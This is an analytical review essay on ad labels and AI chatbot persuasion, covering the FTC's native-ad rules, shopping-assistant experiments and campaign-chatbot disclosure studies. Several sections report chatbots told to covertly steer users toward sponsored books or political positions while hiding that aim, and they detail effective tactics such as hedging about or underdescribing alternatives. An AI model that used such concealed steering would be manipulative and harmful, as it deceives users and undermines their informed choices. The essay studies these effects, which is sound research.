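Advertisers often judge a native ad by its click-through rate, the share of people shown the ad who click on it. In *Native Advertising in Online News*, Anocha Aribarg and Eric Schwartz compared native and display ads in randomized online and field experiments, using click records, eye tracking and surveys. When the ads appeared in the same position on the page, the native ad drew more clicks because it looked more like the editorial content. The display ad drew more visual attention and brand recognition, and people who saw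 it trusted the website more.

An earlier version of this research found the opposite for attention and brand recognition. According to NicheHunt's *Native Ads Resulting in Higher Brand Recognition and Click-through Rate, Study Finds* (2017), native ads did better on both. At the time, Aribarg and Schwartz attributed this to the ads' resemblance and closeness to editorial content. Comparing ads in the same position removes the advantage of closeness, which may explain the reversal. Position could also explain why De Keyzer, Dens and De Pelsmacker, in *The Processing of Native Advertising Compared to Banner Advertising*, reached a different result on Facebook. In their eye-tracking experiment with 90 people, a native ad attracted more and longer attention than a banner.

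An ad that looks like news can get less attention but more clicks, because a reader needs only a glance at the headline to decide that a story sounds interesting. Her click shows that she wanted to read what looked like a story, but it doesn't show that the message changed her mind, because she clicked before reading most of it.

Suppose a bank shows a native ad and a display ad to 1,000 people each. The native ad gets 20 clicks and the display ad gets 10. Most of those who click on the native ad leave when they find a sales pitch, and one opens an account. Three people open an account after seeing the display ad, including one who never clicked but remembered the bank's name. The native ad has twice the click-through rate but a third of the sales. The sales figures don't measure the persuasion effect either, because the bank has no comparison group that saw neither ad. Similarly, users may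 open an AI agent with a playful interface more often, or talk to it for longer, without being any more persuaded.

### When a label works in two directions

A label that helps readers recognize an ad might make the ad less persuasive, but *Disclosure-Driven Recognition of Native Advertising* (2023) examined whether it can also help the advertiser. In the experiment, 206 people in the Netherlands (average age 23) read a blog post about the importance of bicycle lights that mentioned the brand AXA twice. Half saw the line "this post is sponsored by AXA" under the title. The post carried the logo of either AXA or the Dutch justice ministry.

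On average, the label changed neither readers' attitude toward AXA nor their intention to buy its lights. Only 45.2% of readers whose page had the label could later pick it out of a list. The researchers then analyzed the 133 people who correctly remembered whether there had been a label, 47 with one and 86 without. In this group, the average effect was again close to zero, but the researchers found two indirect effects in opposite directions.

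Readers who remembered the label agreed more strongly that the post was advertising. Readers who agreed more strongly were more critical of the post's honesty and credibility, and more critical readers liked AXA less. But the label also made the post seem more open about who had paid for it. Readers who found it more open were less critical and so liked AXA more.

The size of each indirect effect is the product of its steps, all measured on seven-point scales:

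- **Through recognition:** 0.56 × 0.32 × (−0.53) ≈ −0.09
- **Through transparency:** 1.32 × (−0.23) × (−0.53) ≈ +0.16

In the first line, for example, the label raised recognition by 0.56 points, each point of recognition was associated with 0.32 points more criticism, and each point of criticism was associated with a 0.53-point lower opinion of AXA. Both effects are small, and the researchers found no reliable difference in strength between them. The logo at the top of the post did not change either effect.

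These figures may not be causal. The transparency scale included the statement that the post "was labelled as sponsored", so people who had seen the label would score higher almost by definition. Restricting the analysis to people with correct memories also weakened the random assignment, because it removed more than half of the labeled group, probably the less attentive readers, but only about a sixth of the unlabeled group.

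In the full sample, *Disclosure-Driven Recognition of Native Advertising* reports no reliable effect of the label on recognition. Recognition may already have been too high for the label to raise it much, since agreement that the post was advertising or sponsored averaged 5.47 out of 7 across all participants. Amazeen and Wojdynski's 9% came from open-ended answers, and people find it easier to agree with a statement that a post was advertising than to think of it unprompted. The label did make the post seem more transparent in the full sample, which in turn slightly improved attitudes toward AXA.

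Still, the experiment illustrates how a label can affect readers and leave the average unchanged. One possibility is dilution, in which too few readers get through all the steps. Suppose an ad shifts attitudes by A = 4 points among readers who recognize it as an ad and by B = 12 points among the rest. If r is the share who recognize it, the average shift is P = B − r(B − A). Replacing "partner content" with "paid advertisement" raises r from 0.034 to 0.12. P then falls only from 11.7 to 11.0, even though recognizing the ad cuts its effect by two thirds.

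The other possibility is that opposite effects cancel out. Suppose a very prominent label raises r from 0.1 to 0.5. If nothing else changed, P would fall from 11.2 to 8. But if readers also trust the advertiser more for being open, A might rise from 4 to 10, and P would be 11. An experiment that measured only attitudes would show almost no effect, even though 40% of readers had learned something from the label that they would otherwise have missed.

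A more visible label would reduce dilution, but not necessarily persuasion among readers who reward openness. It's debatable whether it should, because those readers know that AXA paid for the post and have decided to trust it anyway.

### The Federal Trade Commission's rule

In the US, Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, but not persuasion as such. In December 2015, the FTC issued a policy statement on how this applies to disguised ads. An ad is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about its nature or source and the false impression is likely to affect their decisions about the product or the ad. The FTC judges the "net impression" of the whole ad, including its format, so an ad can be deceptive "even if every claim in it is true", as the law firm Revision Legal puts it.

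Under the statement, a disclosure cures a misleading format only if it is prominent and unambiguous enough to overcome the false impression. In 1967, the FTC noted that an ad may copy a news article so exactly that the caption "ADVERTISEMENT" becomes meaningless. In 2011 it brought a case over websites that imitated news reports about the products they sold, even though some had the word "Advertorial" in small print at the top. The low recognition rates in the experiments support the FTC's caution about labels.

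Telling people the truth later may not be enough either. In a 1976 case, encyclopedia salespeople had gone to people's homes posing as surveyors or as couriers with gifts. The FTC ordered the company's representatives to show a card stating the purpose of their visit before they went in. The FTC calls this kind of deception a "misleading door opener", and it may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. An ad disguised as a headline is similar, because the reader has already given the advertiser her attention by the time she clicks and finds out it's an ad.

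The 2015 statement appears to remain in force, as the FTC's website still carried the announcement of it in August 2026. The statement explains how the agency applies existing law and is not a separate regulation, so its practical effect depends on enforcement. Ad formats may not be a current priority. *Remarks for Venable Ad Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026), a speech to advertising lawyers in March, focused on price transparency, privacy and AI.

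On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a separate policy statement on AI systems. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the statement would treat a company as potentially deceiving users if the company distorts a system's output to serve undisclosed objectives. The company could reduce that risk by disclosing those objectives clearly and conspicuously enough to change what users expect, but not by burying them in its terms of service. The 2015 statement already applies similar reasoning to search engines, which have to disclose when payment affects the ranking because people expect results ranked by relevance.

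## Shopping assistants that steer buyers to sponsored products

A "Sponsored" label on a news site separates one article from the rest. Sponsored content is harder to separate in a conversation with an AI shopping assistant, because the same model answers the shopper's question, picks products and describes the alternatives. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how much an assistant can steer people toward sponsored products and how many of them notice.

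The 2,012 participants lived in the US and regularly read e-books. Each chose one book to receive from a catalog of 5,495 popular titles, which cost $7.40 on average. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored, although no publisher had paid. If the promotion had no effect, about 20% of people would pick a sponsored book, whatever their tastes, so a rate reliably above that is a persuasion effect.

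### Five versions of the same bookshop

Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. The first was an ordinary search page that listed ten books at a time, with the two sponsored ones at the top. In the other four, people told a chatbot what they wanted, and it showed them a row of five books to swipe through, with the sponsored one first.

In the chat placement version, every book kept its neutral catalog description. In the chat persuasion version, the chatbot wrote the descriptions, with instructions to make the sponsored book much more attractive and never to reveal this. The labeled version used the same kind of persuasion but warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and marked those books "Sponsored". In the subtle version, the chatbot was instructed to promote the sponsored book without raising suspicion and to keep all the descriptions similar in length.

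| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labeled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations, and those who said yes picked out the books they thought the system had favored. Detection accuracy is the average share of those picks that were sponsored, with anyone who reported no bias scored as zero. In the chat persuasion version, 22.3% of people reported bias and about 80% of their picks were correct, for a detection accuracy of roughly 17.9%. On the search page, 11.7% reported bias but only 24.4% of their picks were correct, close to what guessing would produce, so some people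 evidently say yes out of general suspicion.

Persuasive descriptions raised the share choosing a sponsored book to 41 points above chance. The result was similar for all five models, which were among the leading ones at the start of 2026 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b). People reported bias about twice as often when the chatbot was persuading them, so concealment doesn't explain why persuasive descriptions worked better than placement. But more than three quarters of the people it was persuading reported no bias, so concealment may still help explain why the effect was so large.

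### Moving from search to chat

Comparing the search page with the chat placement version gave no clear evidence that a friendly, conversational interface lowers people's guard by itself. Both versions promoted books only by position and described them neutrally. Sponsored choices were 4.4 points higher in chat than in search, but the difference was not statistically significant. The interval runs from −3.9 to 12.7 points, so a moderate effect remains possible. People also reported bias about equally often in the two versions.

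The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of conversation, because search users saw ten books at once and chat users saw five.

People enjoyed the chat more than search, rating it 4.16 out of 5 compared with 3.85. In an advergame, enjoyment can carry over to the brand, but enjoying this chat would have raised the appeal of every book in it equally, so it would not necessarily have led to more sponsored choices. It might have made people more attached to the book they chose, but they were no more likely than search users to keep it when Salvi and colleagues later offered them money instead.

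The experiment leaves a more important question open, because no version of the search page had persuasive descriptions.

| | Neutral descriptions | Persuasive descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | Not tested |
| Chat | 26.8% | 61.2% |

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the influence comes mainly from the models' persuasiveness rather than the conversational format. Their results show that chat has little effect without persuasive text, but cannot show whether chat makes persuasive text more effective.

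The experiment's measurements are compatible with different results for the missing version, a search page with persuasive text. If 57% of people had chosen a sponsored book in that version, persuasive text would add about 34 points in either interface, and chat would add only the same 4 points as before. If 35% had, the text would add about 13 points on a search page and 34 in a chat, so the conversation would more than double the text's effect.

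Either result is plausible. A conversation gives the model more information about a shopper's tastes, and people may treat its suggestions as advice. But Gurney and colleagues found that people were more suspicious of missing information in a conversation than on a web page. Researchers could test this by taking the descriptions a chatbot wrote for one shopper and showing them on a search page to another shopper with a similar request.

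### The warning and the "Sponsored" label

With a warning and labels, 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 percentage points fewer than in the unlabeled version. The difference was not statistically significant. By comparison, disclosing a chatbot's persuasive purpose roughly halved its effect in the policy experiment mentioned earlier.

The unlabeled and labeled versions came from separate studies. The first, which included search placement, chat placement and chat persuasion, ran from January 19 to 26, 2026. The second, which included the labeled and subtle versions, ran from February 9 to 11. Participants were randomly assigned within each study but not between them, so the two samples may have differed. Recruitment and procedures were the same, so any difference was probably small. But OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on February 9, and the news could have made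 some participants in the second study warier of chatbots that sell things.

In the labeled version, people got a warning as well as labels, and the chatbot had to disclose the sponsorship whenever it mentioned a sponsored book elsewhere in the conversation. It occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences, some of which may have worked against each other.

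A small average change could mean that noticing the promotion didn't help people resist it, or that too few additional people noticed. Suppose that everyone who reported bias was fully protected, choosing sponsored books only at the chance rate of 20%. The people who reported nothing must then have chosen them 73% of the time to produce the overall rate of 61.2% in the unlabeled version. Raising the share who report bias from 22.3% to 39.9% would reduce the overall rate to about 52%, a fall of 9 points. The observed fall was 5.7 points, with an interval from a 12.6-point fall to a 1.1-point rise. The data are therefore about as consistent with full protection for those who noticed as with no protection.

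It is also unclear what the bias question measured. About 60% of people in the labeled version reported no bias despite an explicit warning. Some may have missed or forgotten the warning, and others may have known that a book was sponsored without considering the recommendation biased. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but did not apply it to the chatbot's arguments, which is also where native ad labels often fail.

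### Hiding the pitch made it weaker

Only 14.6% of the subtle chatbot's users reported bias, not reliably more than in the placement versions. But the chatbot was also less persuasive, with 40.7% of users choosing a sponsored book. Hiding the persuasion should have increased its effect, but the instructions also made the chatbot hold back on tactics that worked, which reduced its influence even on people who noticed no bias.

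The study randomly assigned people to the labeled and subtle versions, so the two can be compared directly. The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 14.8 percentage points higher with the labeled chatbot. The open but forceful pitch had more influence than the hidden, restrained one. A regulator who looked only at whether users noticed the pitch would rank the two in the opposite order.

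### Doubts about the alternatives

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues had three newer AI models check every book description for eleven tactics. They counted a tactic as present only if all three models agreed, and the results closely matched human coding of a sample.

In the chat persuasion version, the chatbot used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. It connected sponsored books to the user's tastes 65 points more often. It added caveats or warnings to the other books 55 points more often and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Demonstrably false praise was rare, with a difference of 3 points.

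Hedging about the alternatives best predicted whether participants chose a sponsored book. They were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose one when the chatbot hedged about all the other books and none of the sponsored ones than when it treated both groups equally. The difference was 19 points for underdescribing the alternatives and 12 for personalization. Praise had no reliable association with choice, but the chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, so there was little variation to analyze.

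These figures are weaker evidence than the comparisons between versions. The models chose their tactics during each conversation, so participants who were easy to persuade might also have written messages that led the models to use more tactics. All three associations narrowly lost statistical significance when the analysis included features of style such as word count, which overlaps with underdescription.

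Criticism of the alternatives is probably harder to recognize as selling than praise is. Shoppers know that sellers praise their products, so enthusiastic language can trigger what Friestad and Wright call a change of meaning, in which shoppers reinterpret a message as a sales tactic. A caveat about an alternative sounds candid, especially if the shopper doesn't know which book the assistant is supposed to promote. A flat description makes no claim for her to question, and she would have to know what else the assistant could have said about the book to notice an omission.

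However, Salvi and colleagues did not test which tactics people noticed, and underdescription can be visible. In the chat persuasion version, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, which a shopper could spot without reading them. When the subtle chatbot had to keep the lengths similar to avoid suspicion, the difference in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, while the difference in hedging fell only from 55 to 38.

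### Keep the book or take a dollar

Participants paid nothing for the books, so some might have chosen a sponsored one at the chatbot's suggestion without wanting it. To find out how much they valued their choice, the researchers offered them $1 in place of the book. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across versions, with no reliable differences. It was 37.6% in the chat persuasion version and 33.1% in the search version.

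Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots created genuine conviction. The result does make it unlikely that people picked sponsored books just to please the chatbot, because they would then probably have given them up much more readily than other books. But an enthusiastic description can make a book seem worth more than a dollar before anyone has read it, so the test cannot distinguish a good match from a successful sales pitch. Most people in every version also preferred the dollar to a book that typically cost seven times as much, which suggests that they didn't care strongly about their choice.

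The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let people decide again. The share keeping their book fell by 1.2 points in the search version (not statistically significant), 3.2 points in the chat placement version and about 5 points in each of the three persuasion versions. Among the 404 people in the unlabeled persuasion version, 26 switched from the book to the dollar, about one in six of those who had first kept the book, and 5 switched the other way.

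Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop as reactance. Some people may instead have calmly concluded that the description had oversold the book. The drop may also understate regret, because participants could take the dollar but not exchange the book for a different one. Someone who felt misled but still wanted something to read had reason to keep it.

People who had seen the labels reacted about as strongly as those who had not (a drop of 5.0 points compared with 5.2). If they had already learned everything that mattered from the warning and labels, fewer of them should have changed their minds when they learned the rest. They knew that some books were sponsored, but perhaps not that the chatbot had also slanted its descriptions of the other books.

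### Noticing the steering and following it anyway

An earlier experiment looked directly at the choices of people who recognized the steering. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) asked 528 people in the UK to choose between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. Participants first had up to ten minutes to discuss the books with a shopping assistant based on GPT-4. The researchers instructed the assistant to subtly favor *Norwegian Wood* with a random half of participants and *Kafka on the Shore* with the other half, and not to lie in either case.

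In one conversation, for example, a participant told the assistant, which was promoting *Norwegian Wood*, that they liked fantasy and crime. The assistant conceded that *Kafka on the Shore* might seem the natural choice, then asked whether it wasn't exciting to try something new. When the participant agreed, it cited their "adventurous spirit" as a reason to read *Norwegian Wood*. It later warned that the unresolved mysteries in *Kafka on the Shore* might be frustrating. Hedging about the alternative in this way predicted success in the later experiment.

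Reversing the steering changed the share choosing a given book by 36 percentage points. There were only two books, so the assistants moved choices toward their favored book by an average of 18 points compared with a neutral assistant.

About 61% of participants said afterward that the assistant had been trying to influence them, and 96% of those correctly identified the book it favored. They were still significantly more likely to choose the promoted book. The effect appeared somewhat larger among those who had not noticed, but the evidence for the difference was weak. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026), a study of warnings against manipulative chatbots, cites both shopping experiments as a sign that detecting manipulation and resisting it may be separate problems.

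Werner and colleagues show that people can recognize a sales pitch and still follow it. They don't show how much noticing the pitch protects people, because the participants who noticed were not a random group. A forceful conversation, for example, might be both easier to notice and more persuasive, which would hide a protective effect. The choice was also hypothetical and minor, and a person with no preference between two well-regarded novels loses nothing by accepting a seller's suggestion.

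The recognition rates in the two experiments, 61% and 22.3%, probably differ largely because of how the experiments were set up. Werner and colleagues told participants in advance that the assistant served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others. They then asked whether it had pushed a particular book, and offered the chance of a £2 bonus for correct answers. Favoritism was also easier to see with only two books to compare. Some of the people who answered yes may have inferred the favoritism from the question rather than noticing it during the conversation, but 39% still answered incorrectly.

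### How commercial chatbots show ads

ChatGPT's ads at the end of 2026 are much less integrated into the conversation than the persuasion in these experiments. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads are clearly labeled and appear below the chatbot's answer. Only adults on the free plan and the cheaper "Go" plan may see them. OpenAI tells users that ads don't influence answers, run on separate systems and are not visible to the chatbot by default. Each ad has standard parts, including the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and an image. The company is also testing ads that appear while users wait for ChatGPT to generate a picture.

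OpenAI has expanded the program quickly. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the first US test in February and a launch in five more countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan, in August. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* (Schwartz, 2026) reported an expansion to another 26 countries in October. ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

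As described, a ChatGPT ad is closer to the bookshop's placement versions than to its persuasion versions, and it is more clearly separated from the recommendations than either. The 61.2% figure therefore indicates what could happen if a company let advertisers influence the answers themselves, and is not an estimate of these ads' effect.

Separate ads could still benefit from the conversation. OpenAI selects them partly by the topic and intent of the current chat, and *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the company uses a language model to interpret what a user wants across several messages. Ads matched to people's interests in this way might be more effective than the bookshop's sponsored titles, which were assigned at random. An ad for a meal kit might also gain some authority from appearing just below a helpful recipe, much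 as a native ad gains authority from news.

In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. Neither finding shows whether people recognized the ads or how much they influenced purchases. Users can also message an advertiser from an ad while deciding what to buy. If the advertiser replied with a persuasive chatbot, the conversation could be much more like the experiments.

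Users have little way of checking whether an answer is independent of advertising. According to the early 2026 essay *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* on Schneier on Security, many people believed they were seeing paid placements in ChatGPT's responses before OpenAI had started testing ads. Such suspicion can lead people to discount honest recommendations.

The same essay lists ads in Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode for search and Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus. Google is also preparing ads for its Gemini chatbot. Horne (2026) reports in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* that in December the company was seeking an engineering director to develop these ads, which would be matched to users based on context from several messages.

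A retailer has a more direct reason to make its own assistant steer shoppers, because it profits from what they buy. Werner and colleagues point out that online shops may already rank products partly by expected revenue. A shop can apply the same priorities to its assistant's product descriptions, where shoppers would find them harder to notice than in a ranked list.

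## Campaign chatbots: disclosing the machine and disclosing its purpose

A political campaign can use a chatbot to argue for a policy with thousands of people. *Identity disclosure* tells those people that they are dealing with an AI. *Intent disclosure* tells them what view the AI is instructed to promote and how. European Union law now requires identity disclosure for most chatbots but has no similar rule for intent. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr compared the two in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the policy experiment mentioned earlier.

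### One chatbot, three conditions

In late July 2026, 1,500 adults in the UK each rated one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot based on GPT-5.6 Terra, and rated it again. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in an earlier experiment. They told everyone that the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot's instructions were to win people over with facts and evidence, without telling them it was trying to do so.

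A random third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card before the chat with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot, not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. For the remaining third, the card also warned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide this aim, and it gave the position the chatbot would argue for. The card quoted the instructions and explained that the chatbot would use facts, evidence and expert opinions. The chatbot's server received no information about which notice a person had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to it.

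Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice, 13.1 points among those who saw the AI label, and 6.3 points among those who also saw the intent disclosure. These are changes from before to after the chat. Everyone talked to the persuasive chatbot, so there was no comparison group that heard no arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assigned the notices at random, so the differences between the groups are still good evidence of the notices' effects.

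Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out any effect of the AI label large enough to matter. They decided beforehand to treat effects smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as practically zero. After adjusting for people's initial attitudes, they estimated that the label changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The label is therefore unlikely to have reduced persuasion by more than about 2 points out of 13.

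The table shows how the outcomes changed when the researchers added the AI label to the plain chat, and when they added the intent disclosure to the label.

| Outcome | Adding the AI label | Adding the intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude toward the policy (0 to 100) | +0.06 | −6.83 |
| Persuasion knowledge (1 to 7) | −0.14 | +0.71 |
| Counterarguing (1 to 7) | +0.15 | +0.49 |
| Perceived manipulation (1 to 7) | +0.05 | +0.62 |
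| Warmth toward the chatbot (0 to 100) | +1.35 | −5.02 |
| Anger (1 to 7) | +0.02 | +0.13 |

None of the label's effects was statistically significant. All the effects of the intent disclosure were, except the one on anger.

### Why the AI label made no difference

Almost everyone knew they were talking to a machine, even without a notice. When asked afterward who they had talked to, 98% of the people who saw no notice said an AI chatbot, compared with 99% in the other two groups. Of the people shown the label, 97.8% remembered it.

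A label that tells people what they already know has little chance of protecting them. If it gave new information to 2% of participants and made them completely immune to the chatbot, the average shift would fall by only 0.25 points (2% of 12.6), far too little for this experiment to detect. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when someone who mistook a chatbot for a person learns that it is a machine.

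Readers of written messages are less sure of the source. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had generated the text, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author. Only 31% of the people who got no label thought an AI had written the message, compared with 94.6% of those who got the AI label.

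The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label changed what roughly 64% of readers believed about the author. If it affected only those readers, it probably didn't reduce the messages' effect on them by more than about 3 points. So a label can tell people something new without making a message much less persuasive. However, Gallegos and colleagues called the AI an "expert", which may have offset any distrust of machines.

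In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. They told some people that the chatbot was an AI and others that it was an "expert", and made it talk in a more human-like way in some conversations. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. Neither the description nor the tone made a significant difference.

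The description misled many people. In the "expert" group, 45% wrote comments that clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result did not change when Boissin and colleagues excluded those who suspected an AI. More people dropped out of the "expert" group, but the result also held when the researchers assumed that the dropouts had not changed their minds.

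One explanation is that people can judge a factual argument without knowing much about who is making it. *Just the Facts* (2026) linked larger reductions in conspiracy beliefs to factual argument rather than to rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. A chatbot that relied on friendship or personal experience might lose more of its persuasive effect if users learned it was a machine.

Not all studies agree. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, studied conversations about COVID-19 with 554 participants. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, the chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs, but more so when people believed they were talking to a human.

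AI labels also work better on images than on written arguments. In two experiments with social media posts, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels lowered belief in the posts' central claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence that an event happened only if the photograph is real, so labeling it as AI-generated removes that evidence. A label gives readers less reason to doubt an argument about taxes, which can be sound whether a person or a machine wrote it.

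### What the intent disclosure changed

In the campaign experiment, the intent disclosure led people to report that they were more aware of the chatbot trying to influence them and that they silently argued back more, as Friestad and Wright's model would suggest. They reported this after the chat, so some may have been repeating what the disclosure had told them. Their messages during the chat are harder to explain that way. Phrases such as "not convinced" or "I doubt" were used by 15.5% of participants who saw the intent disclosure, compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the AI label.

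Anger was low in every group and hardly rose, so people seem to have discounted the arguments fairly calmly rather than out of reactance. Those who saw the intent disclosure also didn't cut the conversation short, chatting for slightly more rounds than those who saw no notice (3.4 compared with 3.0).

The disclosure may have made more people notice the persuasion, but it probably also gave those who had already noticed it more reason to resist. Persuasion knowledge was already about 4.6 out of 7 without any notice, so many people probably knew what the chatbot was doing. Suppose, hypothetically, that the disclosure raised the share who recognized the attempt from 60% to 80% and changed nothing else. For the average shift to fall from 13 points to 6.3, people who missed the attempt would have to move by about 33 points and people who noticed it by slightly less than zero. Such a large gap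 seems implausible.

For example, it told them that the chatbot was supposed to hide its aim, which may have made the whole campaign seem dishonest. People who saw the intent disclosure considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for organizations that used them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) likewise found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. Knowing a chatbot's aims or slant gives users a reason to doubt its choice of facts, but knowing that it is a machine may not.

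The intent disclosure revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal the aim, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test these separately. If revealing the instruction to conceal caused most of the chatbot's loss of influence, a campaign that openly stated its aim might lose much less. It could still lose some influence even if its arguments were accurate, because the disclosure doesn't help people tell good arguments from bad ones.

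Everyone in the experiment knew that the chat came from a campaign, so even the group that saw no notice had some reason to suspect persuasion. An intent disclosure might make a larger difference on a chatbot that people take to be neutral. But participants saw the disclosure only once, on a page they couldn't skip for ten seconds, and people who saw it every day might stop reading it. Even in the experiment, only 79.1% of those who saw the intent disclosure correctly recalled it. If it affected only those who recalled it, it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points.

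### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

If disclosing a chatbot's aim makes it less persuasive, a company might expect to gain influence by hiding the aim. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden persuasion in everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the assistant normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks.

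In one group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. It was told to do this only when the subject came up naturally, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences. The other two groups used the normal assistant. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about an unrelated topic.

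Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on payments of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical vote. Hidden persuasion moved this vote by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The hidden campaign was weak partly because the assistant rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. People mostly asked about other things, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, but only 60% had seen a mention by the end. The researchers had chosen basic income because it fits into conversations about work and money. A company that wanted to change opinions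 on abortion would have had far fewer openings, since the subject came up in only 0.04% of conversations.

Lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. The share of people who received at least one argument was 51 percentage points higher in the hidden-persuasion group. Dividing the average effect by that difference gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for people who received an argument, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested they would give the assistant many openings received more than twice as many arguments as those expected to give few, but were no more persuaded.

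The arguments were also shorter when the persuasion was hidden. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open. A person asking for help with a budget might read a passing remark about cash payments without thinking about it. In an open conversation, people had to consider the policy, and the chatbot could answer their objections.

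Hiding the aim can therefore weaken persuasion by limiting how often and how forcefully a chatbot argues. The subtle sales chatbot in the bookshop experiment lost influence in the same way. Raising the subject more often would make the campaign easier to notice, and even with the restrained campaign chatbot, people agreed slightly more (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) that the assistant was trying to persuade them. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they had used it as much as the other groups and trusted it about equally.

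### Why 1 point and 21 points are not a fair comparison

The difference between 1 and 21 points does not measure the effect of hiding a chatbot's intent, because the two kinds of persuasion also differed in how many people they reached, how long the arguments were and how much attention people paid to them. A cleaner test would give everyone the same arguments and tell only some of them the chatbot's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran this test with open conversations and found that revealing the purpose made the chatbot less persuasive.

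Timing also differed, because people answered questions about basic income immediately after the open conversation but might have last seen a hidden argument weeks before the survey. Among people who had an opening for a hidden argument within a day of the final survey, Velez and colleagues estimated that receiving one had an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the effect of the open conversation. Fading of the hidden arguments' effect may therefore explain part of the gap, though these people were not a random group.

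An earlier test with the same participants suggests that the topic matters a good deal. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. Its instructions, similar to the hidden ones used later, were to present social media either positively or in a balanced way. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income. People may be easier to persuade about social media, which may explain part of the difference.

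How much influence a campaign gains from openness depends on whether people will talk to its chatbot. Even if a full disclosure of intent halved the effect of the open conversation, to 0.18 standard deviations, it would still be about five times as large as the hidden campaign's effect. But participants had that conversation as part of a paid survey. If only one in five users of an ordinary assistant agreed to such a conversation, and they were as easy to persuade as the participants, the average effect across all users would be about 0.036 standard deviations, roughly the same as the hidden campaign's.

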